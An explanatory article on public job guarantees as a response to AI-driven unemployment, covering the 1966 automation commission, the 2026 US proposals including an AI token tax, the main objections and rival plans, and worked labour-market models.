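# Public job guarantees as a response to automation-driven unemployment

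## Guaranteed public jobs and the fear of automation

A job guarantee is a standing public offer of a paid job to everyone who is able and willing to work. The government pays the wage, usually at one basic rate, and local bodies such as councils or charities often organise the work. Older texts call a government that makes this offer the "employer of last resort", by analogy with a central bank that lends to banks when nobody else will. The idea has returned several times when people feared that machines would take their jobs, most recently in 2026, when American politicians proposed bills and plans in response to job losses from artificial intelligence.

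### What sets a job guarantee apart

A job guarantee differs from a public works programme in that its promise of work is open-ended. Public works also create government-funded jobs, but the jobs are temporary and a budget fixes their number. The New Deal agencies of the 1930s, for example, hired millions of people without promising a job to every applicant. Workfare instead obliges claimants to work to keep a benefit. A person who declines a guaranteed job goes without the wage but faces no other penalty. However, a government that stopped unemployment benefit for everyone who refused a guaranteed job would be running workfare.

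Other policies address the same problem. With a wage subsidy, the government pays part of a worker's wage, but a private employer still decides whom to hire. Retraining teaches workers new skills but depends on a job being available when the course ends. A basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no work requirement.

Economists class a guaranteed job as in-kind support, meaning help given as a particular good, service or job rather than as money to spend freely. The government could give the same person the same money as cash and leave their time free, so anyone who prefers the job has to show that the work itself benefits the worker or the people who use what the worker produces.

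Supporters disagree about how large and how permanent the programme should be. The economist Hyman Minsky proposed a buffer stock, a pool of publicly employed workers that grows when private hiring falls and shrinks when it recovers. Pavlina Tcherneva, an economist at the Levy Economics Institute and a leading advocate, long worked within that framework. Tcherneva (2026), in *After the Wreckage*, now calls it "no longer sufficient". She wants a permanent programme that sets a standard for pay, hours and benefits across the economy and rebuilds public services such as clinics, childcare and care for the elderly. She has given up her earlier view that the guarantee should be as small as possible, because it assumed a well-staffed public sector. She also sees no need for a clear line between guaranteed jobs and ordinary public ones, and points out that village councils in India, social enterprises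 in France and community groups in Argentina have run such programmes.

Using a job guarantee as an employment buffer conflicts with using it to supply essential services. A workforce that shrinks in good times suits work that can stop, such as clearing land or repairing paths, but a clinic cannot let its staff go each time private firms start hiring. The more essential services a guarantee supplies, the less it can work as a buffer, and the more its workers do what regular public employees already do.

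### Unemployment and hiring in late 2026

Technological unemployment arises when machines take over work faster than people find other work. A clerk who loses a job to software and starts another a month later has suffered from technical change but adds little to unemployment.

The headline American figures at the end of 2026 showed little sign of automation-driven unemployment. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), the unemployment rate was 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier, and 6.9 million people were looking for work. In May, however, Representative Greg Casar had posted an op-ed, The American Prospect's *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), which warned of "potential unemployment on par with the Great Depression" and called for a mass employment programme funded by taxing AI.

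However, a low unemployment rate does not always mean plentiful work. Over the year to November, the number of unemployed people fell by about 910,000, but the number of people in work also fell, by about 120,000. The unemployment rate fell because the labour force, meaning people working or looking for work, shrank by about a million. Payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, after an average gain of 67,000 a month over the previous year. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker said that with net immigration near zero, the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month was enough, by most estimates, to hold the unemployment rate steady.

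A job guarantee would also be open to people who aren't counted as unemployed in the headline rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 5.5 million people outside the labour force who wanted a job, and 4.5 million who worked part time because they could not get full-time hours. Not all of them would apply, but the possible demand for guaranteed jobs is clearly larger than 6.9 million people.

The strongest sign of trouble came from office work. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. The researchers found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005 to 2019 trend would predict (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment had dropped by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million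 jobs. The researchers attributed the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

It is uncertain how much of this was caused by AI. The 1.5 million figure is the gap from an extended trend line, so it assumes that office work would have kept growing at its old pace. The drop of 700,000 doesn't depend on that assumption, but the researchers named two other possible causes, higher interest rates and the unwinding of heavy hiring during the pandemic. Their figures on job advertisements come closer to isolating AI's effect. In industries that use AI widely, the share of postings for entry-level jobs in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while the share across the broader economy hardly moved. But industries that adopted AI early may differ from the rest in other ways, including how much they over-hired in 2021 and 2022.

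The unemployment rate among people aged 25 and over with a bachelor's degree was 2.4% in November, half a percentage point lower than a year before. That is hard to reconcile with a collapse of professional work, but easier to reconcile with a shortage of first jobs, because the rate excludes graduates under 25 and counts an older graduate who waits tables as employed. The difference matters for a job guarantee, because an offer of basic-wage work helps someone who has no job but does much less for a 23-year-old who has one and wanted a career in accounting.

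In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil (2026) set out three views of AI's effect on jobs: it hollows them out, reshapes them gradually or creates new ones. Tawil argued that the case for starting to act now does not depend on knowing which view is right. In an essay described by Irwin and Brown, Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on economic policy, put full employment ahead of cash compensation for lost jobs. He proposed spending revenue from AI-driven productivity gains on jobs in caregiving, education and public services.

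### The automation commission of 1966

Sperling's list of jobs has a close precedent from the mid-1960s. Computer-directed machines were spreading through factories and offices, and the press and the public were in what McGee's *Confronting Automation* calls an "automation panic". Unemployment had been about 3% at the end of the Korean War in 1953 and had stayed above that level at the peak of each business cycle since. In August 1964 Congress created a commission to find out whether technology was to blame. Its 14 members included the union leader Walter Reuther, Thomas Watson Jr. of the computer maker IBM, the civil rights leader Whitney Young and the economist Robert Solow.

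The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), rejected the idea that machines would soon make paid employment obsolete. It found that output per hour in the private economy had grown by about 3.2% a year since 1947, up from 2% in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War. The commission did not consider this increase a sharp break and expected none within the next ten years.

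The commission explained unemployment with arithmetic. When each worker produces more, the same output needs fewer workers, while new people keep entering the labour force. To keep unemployment from rising, total output must therefore grow at least as fast as productivity and the labour force combined, less any fall in average working hours. If productivity grows by 3% a year, the labour force by 1.5%, and hours shrink by 0.5%, output must grow by 4% to keep the unemployment rate steady. Between 1953 and 1960 American output grew by only 2.4% a year. The commission calculated that another 0.4 percentage points a year would have stopped unemployment from rising, and noted that faster growth after 1960 had brought the rate down from 5.6% to 4.1%. It concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", with technical change determining which workers lost their jobs and total spending determining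 how many people stayed unemployed.

On that reasoning, tax cuts and public spending should be the main remedy for unemployment. The case for public jobs came from a limit on that remedy. The commission pictured the labour market as a queue, with the workers employers most want at the front. Extra spending gets the people at the front hired first, and by the time it reaches those at the back, firms are short of labour and prices are rising. Training can move a person up the queue, or let general spending reach further down it before inflation starts, but training also has limits. The government could instead start at the back and create jobs that suit the people there.

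Under the proposal that followed, Congress would appropriate about $2 billion to start a five-year programme with some 500,000 full-time jobs, and would expand it each year as experience and the labour market allowed. The federal government would pay for the jobs, and state and local governments, nonprofit bodies and federal agencies would apply to provide them. Wages would not fall below the federal minimum, with a possible partial exemption for young people. The new workers would join existing staffs as regular employees, meet the usual performance standards, and receive basic education, training and counselling. Better pay elsewhere was meant to encourage them to move to other jobs.

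The members also estimated how many useful jobs of this kind the country could offer to people with relatively low skills:

| Field | Potential jobs (millions) |
|---|---|
| National beautification | 1.3 |
| Medical institutions and health services | 1.2 |
| Educational institutions | 1.1 |
| Welfare and home care | 0.7 |
| Urban renewal and sanitation | 0.65 |
| Public protection | 0.35 |
| Total | 5.3 |

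These totals deserve some caution because the commission cited only "various unpublished sources" for them. They exceed the roughly 3 million Americans who were out of work at the time, which suggests that the members did not expect to run short of tasks. However, the initial funding would have covered only half a million jobs, enough for about one unemployed person in six. The plan aimed to guarantee work, taking literally a promise in the Employment Act of 1946 of useful work for all who were able and willing, but it would have begun as a capped public works programme.

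The budget comes to $4,000 a job. A full year's work at the minimum wage, then $1.25 an hour, paid about $2,600, which left some room for higher wages, supervision, training and materials. The commission argued that employing the unemployed was "in an important sense, almost costless", since they already consumed and did not produce. This claim concerns the economy's resources, not Treasury spending, and it holds only for workers who would otherwise have stayed idle, not those whom a private firm or a city government would have hired anyway. The commission evidently saw the danger of funding jobs that a city would have paid for itself, because it required applicants to show that they would not cut existing jobs or undermine labour standards. It dismissed the concern about make-work in a single sentence, on the ground that society had a growing need for the services.

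The commission recommended public jobs for people who could work and an income floor for those who could not or should not, such as the old, the disabled and families without an earner. Public assistance at the time took away a dollar of benefit for each dollar a family earned, which the commission called absurd in a society that prized work. It asked Congress to study a "minimum income allowance", or negative income tax, under which the Treasury would pay cash to people below a set income and withdraw only part of it as they earned more. Proposals at the time ranged in cost from $2 billion to more than $20 billion a year.

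By the time the commission reported, alarm over automation had faded. Unemployment had fallen from about 5.0% in August 1964 to 3.8% in February 1966, according to *Automation and Job Loss* (2014), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist. The members insisted that their recommendations still stood, but Congress enacted neither the permanent job programme nor the minimum income allowance. Public service jobs did return in the 1970s, though more grudgingly. President Nixon accepted a 1971 law because its jobs were "transitional" and the law would expire after two years, and a wider employment act in 1973 nearly failed because the White House opposed its funding for such jobs. In 1975 the chairman of the Federal Reserve made a very different proposal from the commission's, that the government become employer of last resort and pay 10% below the minimum wage.

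The commission's 1966 diagnosis proved right for its own decade. It applies to AI only if higher spending still creates work that people, rather than machines, will do. If AI can also do much of the new work, more spending will move fewer people out of unemployment, and a programme meant for the people employers hire last could become a large and permanent employer. The commission also designed its jobs for people with few qualifications, whereas the shortage of jobs in 2026 is in office careers.

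### Four objections

Critics of job guarantees, old and new, return to four points:

- A guaranteed job creates a wage floor, the lowest wage private employers can pay once workers have the alternative. Firms that cannot afford it may hire fewer people or raise their prices, though Tcherneva calls the pressure on employers "a feature, not a bug".
- Public workers may take over work from private firms, contractors or regular public staff. A local government may also spend its grant on people it would have employed anyway, so that the number of jobs does not rise.
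- Each job may cost too much. The gross cost takes in everything the government spends on the job for a year, including supervision and materials, and the net cost subtracts benefits no longer paid and taxes recovered.
- The work may be make-work, which means that its output, plus any worth of the working itself, does not cover materials, supervision and the worker's time.

No single kind of evidence can show how a job guarantee affects private wages, whether it competes with firms and regular staff, what it costs, and whether its work is useful. A guarantee may change the pay of people who never join it, so researchers have to compare whole labour markets with and without the programme, not just follow participants. Economic theory can help by identifying the conditions under which a wage floor would reduce private hiring. Researchers can look for competition with firms and regular staff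 in payrolls, contracts and local budgets. Cost estimates start from accounts, but estimating the net cost also requires a judgement about what the workers would have done otherwise. Somebody has to inspect a road, or ask the people who received care, to find out whether the work was worth doing. Surveys can establish whether people would rather have a job than a payment, but that preference does not show whether the job produces anything useful.

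## What the proposals would do and who would pay

A tax on AI companies would fund several of the American proposals of 2026. They differ more over whether an unemployed person would have a right to a job. Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act would pay local bodies to create jobs. The Federal Jobs Guarantee Development Act, from Representative Bonnie Watson Coleman and Senator Cory Booker, would test a guarantee in a few places. Representative Ayanna Pressley wants a nationwide legal right to a job. Britain has promised paid placements to young people who have been on benefits for a long time.

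| | AI Tax and Work Protection Act | Jobs Guarantee Development Act | Pressley resolution | British youth scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | AI tax receipts, at rates that rise with unemployment | High local unemployment | Nothing; always open | 18 months on benefit |
| Who could get a job | Adults whom grant winners choose to hire | Adults in pilot areas | Everyone | People aged 18 to 21 |
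| Pay | Applicable minimum wage or more, with health cover and paid leave | Local wage floor, with health cover and paid leave | At least $25 an hour | Minimum wage for 25 hours a week |
| Employer | States, local bodies, tribes, schools, nonprofits | Local governments and tribal bodies | Locally run programmes | Participating employers |
| Who pays | AI companies | Federal government | Federal government | National government |
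| A guarantee? | No | Yes, within the pilot areas | Yes, but a resolution is not law | Yes, for six months |

### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the bill, H.R. 10044, on 6 August 2026 with Representatives Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. According to the official record (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, 2026), the bill is meant to tax the use of AI tokens and set up a Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor. Casar's model for the agency is the Works Progress Administration of the 1930s, which had the same initials.

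Tokens are the small units of data that AI models process, and AI companies usually charge by them. Each year a company would work out its tax in two ways and pay whichever came to more. PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary from a site that tracks legislation, gives the two calculations at their lowest rates:

- The token calculation takes 2% of the fair market value of the tokens the company processes.
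- The transaction calculation takes 3% of what the company receives for AI services and from certain dealings with affiliated companies.

A company with $1 billion of such receipts would owe $30 million under the transaction calculation. The token calculation would be higher only if the company's tokens were worth over $1.5 billion, which could happen if it gave much of its service away or sold it cheaply. Casar told the New York Times, in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, that the tax uses both calculations because companies could change the definition of a token to pay less under a token tax alone.

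Both rates would rise with unemployment. The bill measures unemployment by U-4, which counts the unemployed plus "discouraged" workers, who want a job but have stopped looking because they believe there is none for them. The lowest rates would apply while U-4 is at or below 5%. U-4 usually runs a few tenths of a point above the headline unemployment rate, which was 4.0% in November, so companies would start by paying the lowest rates.

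Casar set a more exact goal in his May op-ed for The American Prospect. He wanted to create jobs as fast as AI eliminates them and to adjust the tax until that happened. He compared this to the Universal Service Fund, which charges telephone providers a rate that changes every quarter to raise what the fund needs. The unemployment rate is a crude substitute for a count of jobs lost to AI. A recession caused by an oil shock would raise unemployment, and with it the tax on AI companies, even if AI had eliminated no jobs. The rate also doesn't count people who settle for worse jobs, and it falls when laid-off workers retire early.

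Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, need a separate rule because there may be no sale to tax. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) outlines a rule under which a company that deploys such a model pays the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. Tax officials would then have to establish why the company adopted the model. A firm that installed a model and later left a retiring clerk's post empty could plausibly deny that the two were connected.

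The sponsors also want the tax to save existing jobs. Employers pay payroll tax on wages but not on software, which Casar calls a tax break for automation. At the starting rates, the bill would offset little of that advantage. An employer who replaces a clerk on $60,000 a year saves about $4,600 in payroll tax. If the AI service costs $10,000 a year and the seller passes on the full 3% tax, the employer pays $300 more. Most of the bill's effect on employment would therefore have to come from how the government spent the money.

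All the receipts would go into a trust fund. The Work Protection Administration could spend up to a fifth of the fund each year on existing federal training programmes and would award competitive grants to states, local governments, tribes, schools, colleges and nonprofits. PolicyRisk counts 17 permitted fields, among them childcare, health, housing, conservation and local news. Grant winners would hire adults for at least 30 hours a week and pay at least the minimum wage that applies locally. They would also have to provide health insurance comparable to that of federal employees and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. The sponsors present the jobs as a way to offset AI layoffs, but the hiring conditions in PolicyRisk's summary do not require applicants to prove they lost a job to AI.

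A condition new to this kind of law requires a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company, to perform the main duties of each job. Without this rule, a city could win a grant for ten clerks, keep only two and spend some of the money on software. A nurse could presumably still use AI to write up notes, since nursing would remain the main duty. The Department of Labor would have to decide harder cases, such as a translator who spends the day correcting machine translations.

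The natural-person rule, which guarantees that a human does the work, could strengthen the objection about make-work in some workplaces. In a records office, it could oblige the grant winner to pay people for typing that software does at a fraction of the price. Families lose nothing from the rule in a nursery or a care home, where much of what they want is the attention of another person. Somebody would therefore still have to check whether the work needs a human.

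H.R. 10044 would not give individuals a right to a job. Local bodies would apply for grants, and people living where nobody had applied, or where the application had failed, would get no job offer. Grant winners would choose their own staff and could turn applicants away. Hiring would stop when the trust fund ran out, even if people still wanted work. The bill would create a public works programme with a budget designed to grow in bad times, and the number of people it could employ would depend on the cost of each job.

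The conflict between a temporary buffer and lasting services also arises in the bill. The agency would favour permanent, full-time posts, but the tax rate would fall again as unemployment fell, so a childcare centre could lose part of its funding in a recovery unless AI sales had grown enough to make up the difference. Treasury could also suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency, which might well coincide with mass unemployment.

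The bill lapses when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, because bills do not carry over from one Congress to the next. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it and restart its passage through the House committees on Education and Workforce and on Ways and Means. An earlier House bill for job guarantee grants, the *Workforce Promotion and Access Act*, expired with the previous Congress.

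### A local pilot, a national right and a youth placement

Watson Coleman's bill, H.R. 7566, comes closer to a real guarantee, though over a small territory. The *Federal Jobs Guarantee Development Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) directs the Secretary of Labor to fund a pilot programme in up to 15 areas. Local governments and tribal bodies in places with high unemployment would compete for grants, and residents aged 18 and over in the winning places would receive offers of work. The terms include a local wage floor, health insurance, paid family and sick leave and up to eight weeks of paid training (PolicyRisk, *Federal Jobs Guarantee Development Act of 2026*).

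In NJFAC's *Booker, Watson Coleman Reintroduce Legislation to Establish a Pilot*, Watson Coleman argues that bridges need repair, water pipes are toxic and families cannot find childcare because local governments lack the money to pay people for the work. This case for the bill does not depend on any forecast about AI. It is a reason to fund local services whether or not anybody is unemployed, and it leaves open whether the people out of work in a given town could repair its bridges.

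A pilot would let researchers compare private pay in towns with and without a guarantee, which H.R. 10044 would not easily allow. The comparison would be weaker if the towns selected had the most capable officials, since those towns might have recovered faster anyway. The Department of Labor could avoid much of this problem by choosing at random among the applicants that met its standards.

The Office of Rep. Ayanna Pressley's *Federal Jobs Guarantee Resolution* (2024) promises the most. It would give everyone an enforceable legal right to a job, with federal funding and local management. The work would range from childcare to public transport, with union protection and a minimum wage of $25 an hour, according to The Root. Funding would be non-discretionary, so Congress would not have to approve it each year. An enforceable right needs this kind of funding because the cost depends on how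 many people take the jobs. Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026) reported in October that Pressley had reintroduced the resolution, with the minimum wage still at $25 or more.

At that wage, a full-time job would pay $52,000 a year and attract many people who already have jobs. When announcing the pilot bill, Booker said that nearly 40 million Americans earned less than $17 an hour, compared with 7.5 million who were unemployed. A shop assistant earning $16 an hour would earn over 50% more by switching. Unless private employers raised their pay, the programme could receive several times as many applicants as there are unemployed people. Pressley considers this pressure on employers to raise pay one of the benefits.

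The resolution would not employ anyone. The Lobby News' *Recognizing the duty of the Federal Government* summarises the February 2024 version as expressing the view of the House that the federal government has a duty to create a job guarantee. That version did not get past committee. Even if the House adopted the resolution, Congress would still have to pass a law to set up and fund the programme.

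Senator Elizabeth Warren has also called for a job guarantee. In a Time op-ed, she proposed an excise tax on the energy that data centres use, along with a wealth tax and a corporate minimum tax. CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes* quotes her as saying the money would help to build a country "where every American is guaranteed a good job". But in the passage in Common Dreams, she wants "a new jobs guarantee", with free education and apprenticeships, if AI transforms work. Warren and Casar both support a Working Families Party platform that includes a federal jobs programme, which NOTUS describes as part of the fight between the Democrats' left and centre.

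Senator Brian Schatz has drafted two measures that are closer to an emergency plan. According to *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026), which cites an Axios report, they would tax the revenue of AI companies, help state and local governments hire people who had lost their jobs, and start an automatic federal response once unemployment stayed above 5.5% for two consecutive quarters. With the labour force at its November 2026 size, 5.5% is about 9.5 million unemployed people, 2.6 million more than were unemployed that month. A trigger like this avoids spending on a crisis that never comes, but it delays the response until unemployment has been high for at least six months, and it would take longer still for the first person to start work.

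Britain's scheme is much narrower. In its November 2025 budget the government promised a six-month paid placement to every eligible person aged 18 to 21 who had spent 18 months on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, while looking for work. The state pays the employer the full cost of 25 hours a week at the minimum wage. Ministers said that young people who refused a placement without good reason could lose benefits, which makes the scheme partly workfare. Eighteen months is a long wait at that age, but it means the state pays for few young people who would soon have found work by themselves. After the placement, the young person needs an employer willing to pay the wage.

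### Why supporters want jobs rather than payments

Many politicians who want to tax AI companies would give the money to everyone. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in those companies. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of models, with the proceeds "redistributed in some way". The lowest transaction tax in H.R. 10044 is also 3%, so the bill and Amodei's proposal differ mainly in how they would use the money. Casar has called a small basic income for everyone "dystopic".

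The fullest case against equal payments came from Gene Sperling, who joined Casar's press call for the bill. Sperling (2026), in *On AI*, an essay of 20 November with the subtitle "It's Full Employment, Stupid!", finds four weaknesses in basic income, in dividends from a public AI fund and in plans to give every citizen shares:

- They undervalue the dignity, purpose and company that people get from work.
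- They overlook full employment as a source of workers' bargaining power. Employers who cannot easily find replacements have to share more of the gains from productivity.
- Their cost would crowd out spending on new jobs.
- They miss the chance to create jobs in care, education and other fields where the country has large unmet needs.

One argument for a job guarantee over equal payments to everyone is cost. Paying each of roughly 340 million Americans $1,000 a year would cost $340 billion, and $1,000 does not replace anybody's salary. A jobs programme spends money only on the much smaller number of people who take the jobs. However, this argument does not apply to cash sent only to people who have lost their work, which would probably cost less per person than a job with supervision and materials.

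Sperling accepts in his account of the New Deal that public jobs can cost more than cash relief. Franklin Roosevelt's aides told him that sending cheques to the unemployed could be significantly cheaper than housing, transporting, feeding and supervising them on public projects. Roosevelt chose the projects anyway because he thought relief without work would damage people's self-respect. He also believed that taxpayers would support social programmes for longer if the recipients contributed what they could, which Sperling calls a "compact of contribution". Sperling rejects the strict work requirements that politicians have defended in similar language, because he says they punish people who are ill or caring for relatives. He would count much of that care as work and pay people for it.

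Sperling's evidence for the value of work comes largely from the harm done by long unemployment, including worse health, more divorces and higher mortality. It is a strong reason for preventing long unemployment, but it supports public jobs only so far as they restore what people lost with their old jobs. A laid-off lawyer may not recover much of that by clearing paths. Sperling's emphasis on "dignified new jobs" suggests that he sees this difficulty. Such jobs also cost more, since work in education or care requires trained staff and managers.

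Tcherneva, whose April 2026 paper called for a permanent programme rather than a temporary buffer, argues that a job guarantee would also help people who already have jobs. In her view, employers can impose low pay and unpredictable hours partly because workers fear unemployment. A standing offer of a decent public job would reduce that fear for every worker, including those who never took it up. She thinks the guarantee has to stay open when unemployment is low, because some employers treat workers badly even in a boom.

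H.R. 10044 resembles Tcherneva's plan in the services it lists and its preference for permanent posts. But workers can credibly threaten to leave a private job only if they are certain of getting a public one, and under H.R. 10044 they would get one only if a local body won a grant and chose them. The $25 wage and legal right to a job in Pressley's resolution would meet Tcherneva's standard much better, but they would also commit the government to far more spending in years when private jobs were plentiful.

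### The case against, and rival plans

Some critics object to acting now. The Tax Foundation, a research group that generally favours low and neutral taxes, finds no evidence of massive disruption and sees only a weak case that AI is the main cause of the poor market for entry-level office jobs. It accepts that AI could become more disruptive than any earlier technology, but considers it misguided to base policy on the assumption that this is imminent. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports H.R. 10044, answers that the tax will raise little revenue if the forecasts of mass job loss prove wrong.

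Booth's answer is only partly right. The rates would stay low if unemployment did, but the receipts depend on AI sales, which could grow enormously if AI made workers more productive without replacing them. AI companies would then pay 3% of a very large sum to solve a problem that had not arisen. The better defence is that a new agency needs rules, staff and a list of workable projects before it can hire anybody. Casar would rather prepare these in advance than during a crisis, even if the crisis never comes.

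Economists also object to the tax itself because an excise on AI raises the price of one particular tool, so some firms will keep using a costlier method to avoid the tax. A tax on profits lets firms choose the best method and takes a share of what they earn. Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes the principle that taxes should not favour one way of producing over another as a common theme among experts across the political spectrum. The excise in H.R. 10044 would also apply equally to software that replaces a call centre and software that helps a doctor find a tumour.

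Casar replies that corporate profits may have nothing to do with AI, whereas a token tax would raise more as AI use grows, and would raise money even if layoffs begin before AI companies make a profit. He also sees slower adoption as partly a benefit, because it gives workers more time to adapt. These arguments support tying revenue to AI, but in making them he concedes the economists' point that the tax would discourage its use. He answers the worry that American companies would fall behind Chinese ones by saying that he does not want a race to the bottom.

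Other legislators accept the need to prepare but would rather strengthen existing programmes. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed a tax credit for companies that train workers in AI skills, worth 30% of the expense up to $2,500 per employee a year. Casar compares offering only training during mass unemployment to "swimming lessons" on the Titanic. The comparison is fair if jobs are disappearing everywhere, but not if employers are short of people with particular skills.

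Better unemployment insurance is the more serious alternative to a job guarantee. Senator Ron Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act would double the duration of benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped (CBS News, *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would raise benefits and pay for worker programmes with taxes on AI and digital advertising (Bramwell, *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly's Labor-Focused 'AI Horizon Fund'*, 2026). The Brookings Institution's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, 2026) estimates the cost of a new form of insurance for workers displaced by AI.

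Unemployment insurance has practical advantages over public jobs. State offices already pay it, so more money can reach people within weeks, and nobody has to invent projects or find supervisors. Benefits rise with previous earnings up to a limit, and an accountant who receives them can spend the day looking for another accounting job. If most displaced people find new work within a year, 52 weeks of benefits would support them until then for less money than a public job.

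Unemployment insurance depends on past earnings, and the shortage of white-collar jobs that the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found comes from firms not hiring people in the first place. A new graduate with no earnings generally cannot claim benefits, however long they last. Longer benefits also don't create jobs for people whose occupations have permanently shrunk. Warren would strengthen unemployment insurance to support families while workers get back on their feet, and would also guarantee a job to those who need one.

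## Theory: what a guaranteed wage does to private wages, hiring and prices

A job guarantee would affect many more people than it employs, because it changes the worst job offer anyone has to accept. Someone who can start a public job at $15 an hour has little reason to take a private one at $12, so the guaranteed wage becomes the wage floor.

The floor covers conditions as well as pay. If guaranteed jobs come with health insurance and regular hours, a private employer who offers neither has to pay extra to compensate. Wray (1997), in *Government as Employer of Last Resort*, noted that a government could use this pressure to spread health insurance through private firms without requiring them to provide it. He expected some jobs, such as those in sport and the arts, to still pay less than the floor because people enjoy the work or hope for large rewards later.

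A legal minimum wage sets a weaker floor than a guaranteed job does, because it forbids low pay but doesn't require anyone to hire. According to Wray, Minsky always argued that the effective minimum wage is zero as long as anyone is unemployed.

### A town of 100 workers

Suppose a town has 100 workers, all of whom will work at any wage. Private employers want to hire L workers at an hourly wage of w dollars, where L = 120 − 2w, so they want two fewer workers for each extra dollar on the wage. Without a guarantee, the wage settles at $10, where employers want exactly 100 workers.

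Now the government offers everyone a job at $15. Nobody will work for less, so private employers hire 120 − 30 = 90 people, and the other 10 join the public pool. Then automation reduces demand to L = 110 − 2w, so employers want 10 fewer workers at every wage.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Wage without a guarantee | $10 | $5 |
| Private jobs without a guarantee | 100 | 100 |
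| Private jobs with a $15 guarantee | 90 | 80 |
| Guaranteed jobs | 10 | 20 |
| Public wage bill per hour | $150 | $300 |

Without the guarantee, automation halves workers' pay in this town but leaves nobody out of work. The guarantee protects their pay, but the number of workers in the public pool doubles.

The same demand curve shows how much the public work has to be worth. Before automation, the 10 people in the pool would have produced between $10 and $15 an hour each in private jobs, or $12.50 on average. If their public work is worth less than that plus the cost of materials and supervision, the town produces less than it would without the guarantee. After automation, the 20 people in the pool would have produced between $5 and $15, or $10 on average. Automation therefore doubles the public wage bill but lowers the value that the public work has to reach, because the private work it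 replaces is worth less.

The size of the pool depends on how strongly employers react to wages. If demand were L = 105 − 0.5w, the market wage would still be $10, but a $15 guarantee would move only two or three people into the pool. The example also starts with nobody unemployed. If some people were already jobless, they would join the pool too, and their spending would create some private jobs. Wray suggested that a national pool of 8 million might eventually shrink to 4 million for this reason.

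Wray expected a higher wage floor to lead to a mixture of higher prices, higher productivity and lower profits, and accepted that some low-wage jobs would disappear. In Social Europe's *Job Guarantee Programs* (2018), the economist Thomas Palley warned that better pay and conditions could price the least productive workers out of private employment, as a high minimum wage might. Those workers would still have a job and an income under a guarantee, but the government would pay their wages.

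### When an employer has power over wages

The town's employers compete for workers and have to pay the going wage. But a care home that is the only large employer in a rural district has to raise its wage to attract more staff, and it generally has to pay the higher wage to its existing staff too. Economists call this kind of wage-setting power monopsony, and it can reverse the result.

Suppose each carer brings in $20 an hour for the care home, and the number of people willing to work equals the hourly wage in dollars, so that 10 people would work for $10 and 11 for $11. With 10 carers, the home pays $100 an hour in wages. To hire an eleventh, it would have to pay all of them $11, or $121. The extra carer would cost $21 and bring in $20, so the home stops at 10, even though an eleventh person would do the work for $11.

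A guarantee at $15 encourages the home to hire more people. It must pay every carer $15 anyway, so hiring one more adds only $15 an hour to its wage bill. If people choose the care home when a public job pays the same, the home hires all 15 who want work at that wage. Private employment rises by half, no one takes a public job, and the home's surplus over wages falls from $100 an hour to $75. If the guaranteed wage were above $20, the home would lose money on every carer and close.

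Automation can cause a guaranteed wage that once created private jobs to destroy them. If cheap monitoring devices cut the revenue from each carer to $14 an hour, the $15 wage that had created five jobs would now close the home. Without a guarantee, the home would have kept seven carers at $7 an hour. A government would therefore have to review the wage as technology changed, and one national rate would probably create private jobs in some districts while destroying them in others.

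Tcherneva believes employers have a great deal of this power. She argues that firms currently "do not have to compete" for workers, and cites small wage gains after the pandemic and a fall in labour's share of national income to historic lows. But labour's share would also fall if machines were replacing workers in a competitive market. A wage floor raises private employment if the cause is employers' power, but lowers it if the cause is automation in a competitive market.

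### The buffer stock and the price level

The economists who developed the modern job guarantee wanted it to control inflation as well as unemployment. They modeled it on the buffer stocks that governments use to steady crop prices. The government buys wheat at a set price when the market is weak, stores it, and sells it when the price rises. In 1965 Minsky described guaranteed work at the minimum wage as "analogous to the price supports for agricultural products". By 1986 he was calling for an "infinitely elastic demand for labor" at a floor wage, meaning that the government should hire everyone who applied at that wage, regardless of the profits businesses expected to make.

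The American investor Warren Mosler based his version of the job guarantee on the government's monopoly over its currency. He argued in *Full Employment AND Price Stability* that because people need dollars to pay their taxes, the government can decide what they must do to earn them. Like any monopolist, it can set either the price or the quantity of what it supplies and let the market determine the other. In his view, governments currently fix how much they spend, pay market prices, and rely on unemployment to hold those prices down. He proposed fixing one price, the guaranteed wage, and letting the number of public workers vary. He compared this to the gold standard, under which anyone could sell gold to the government at a fixed price.

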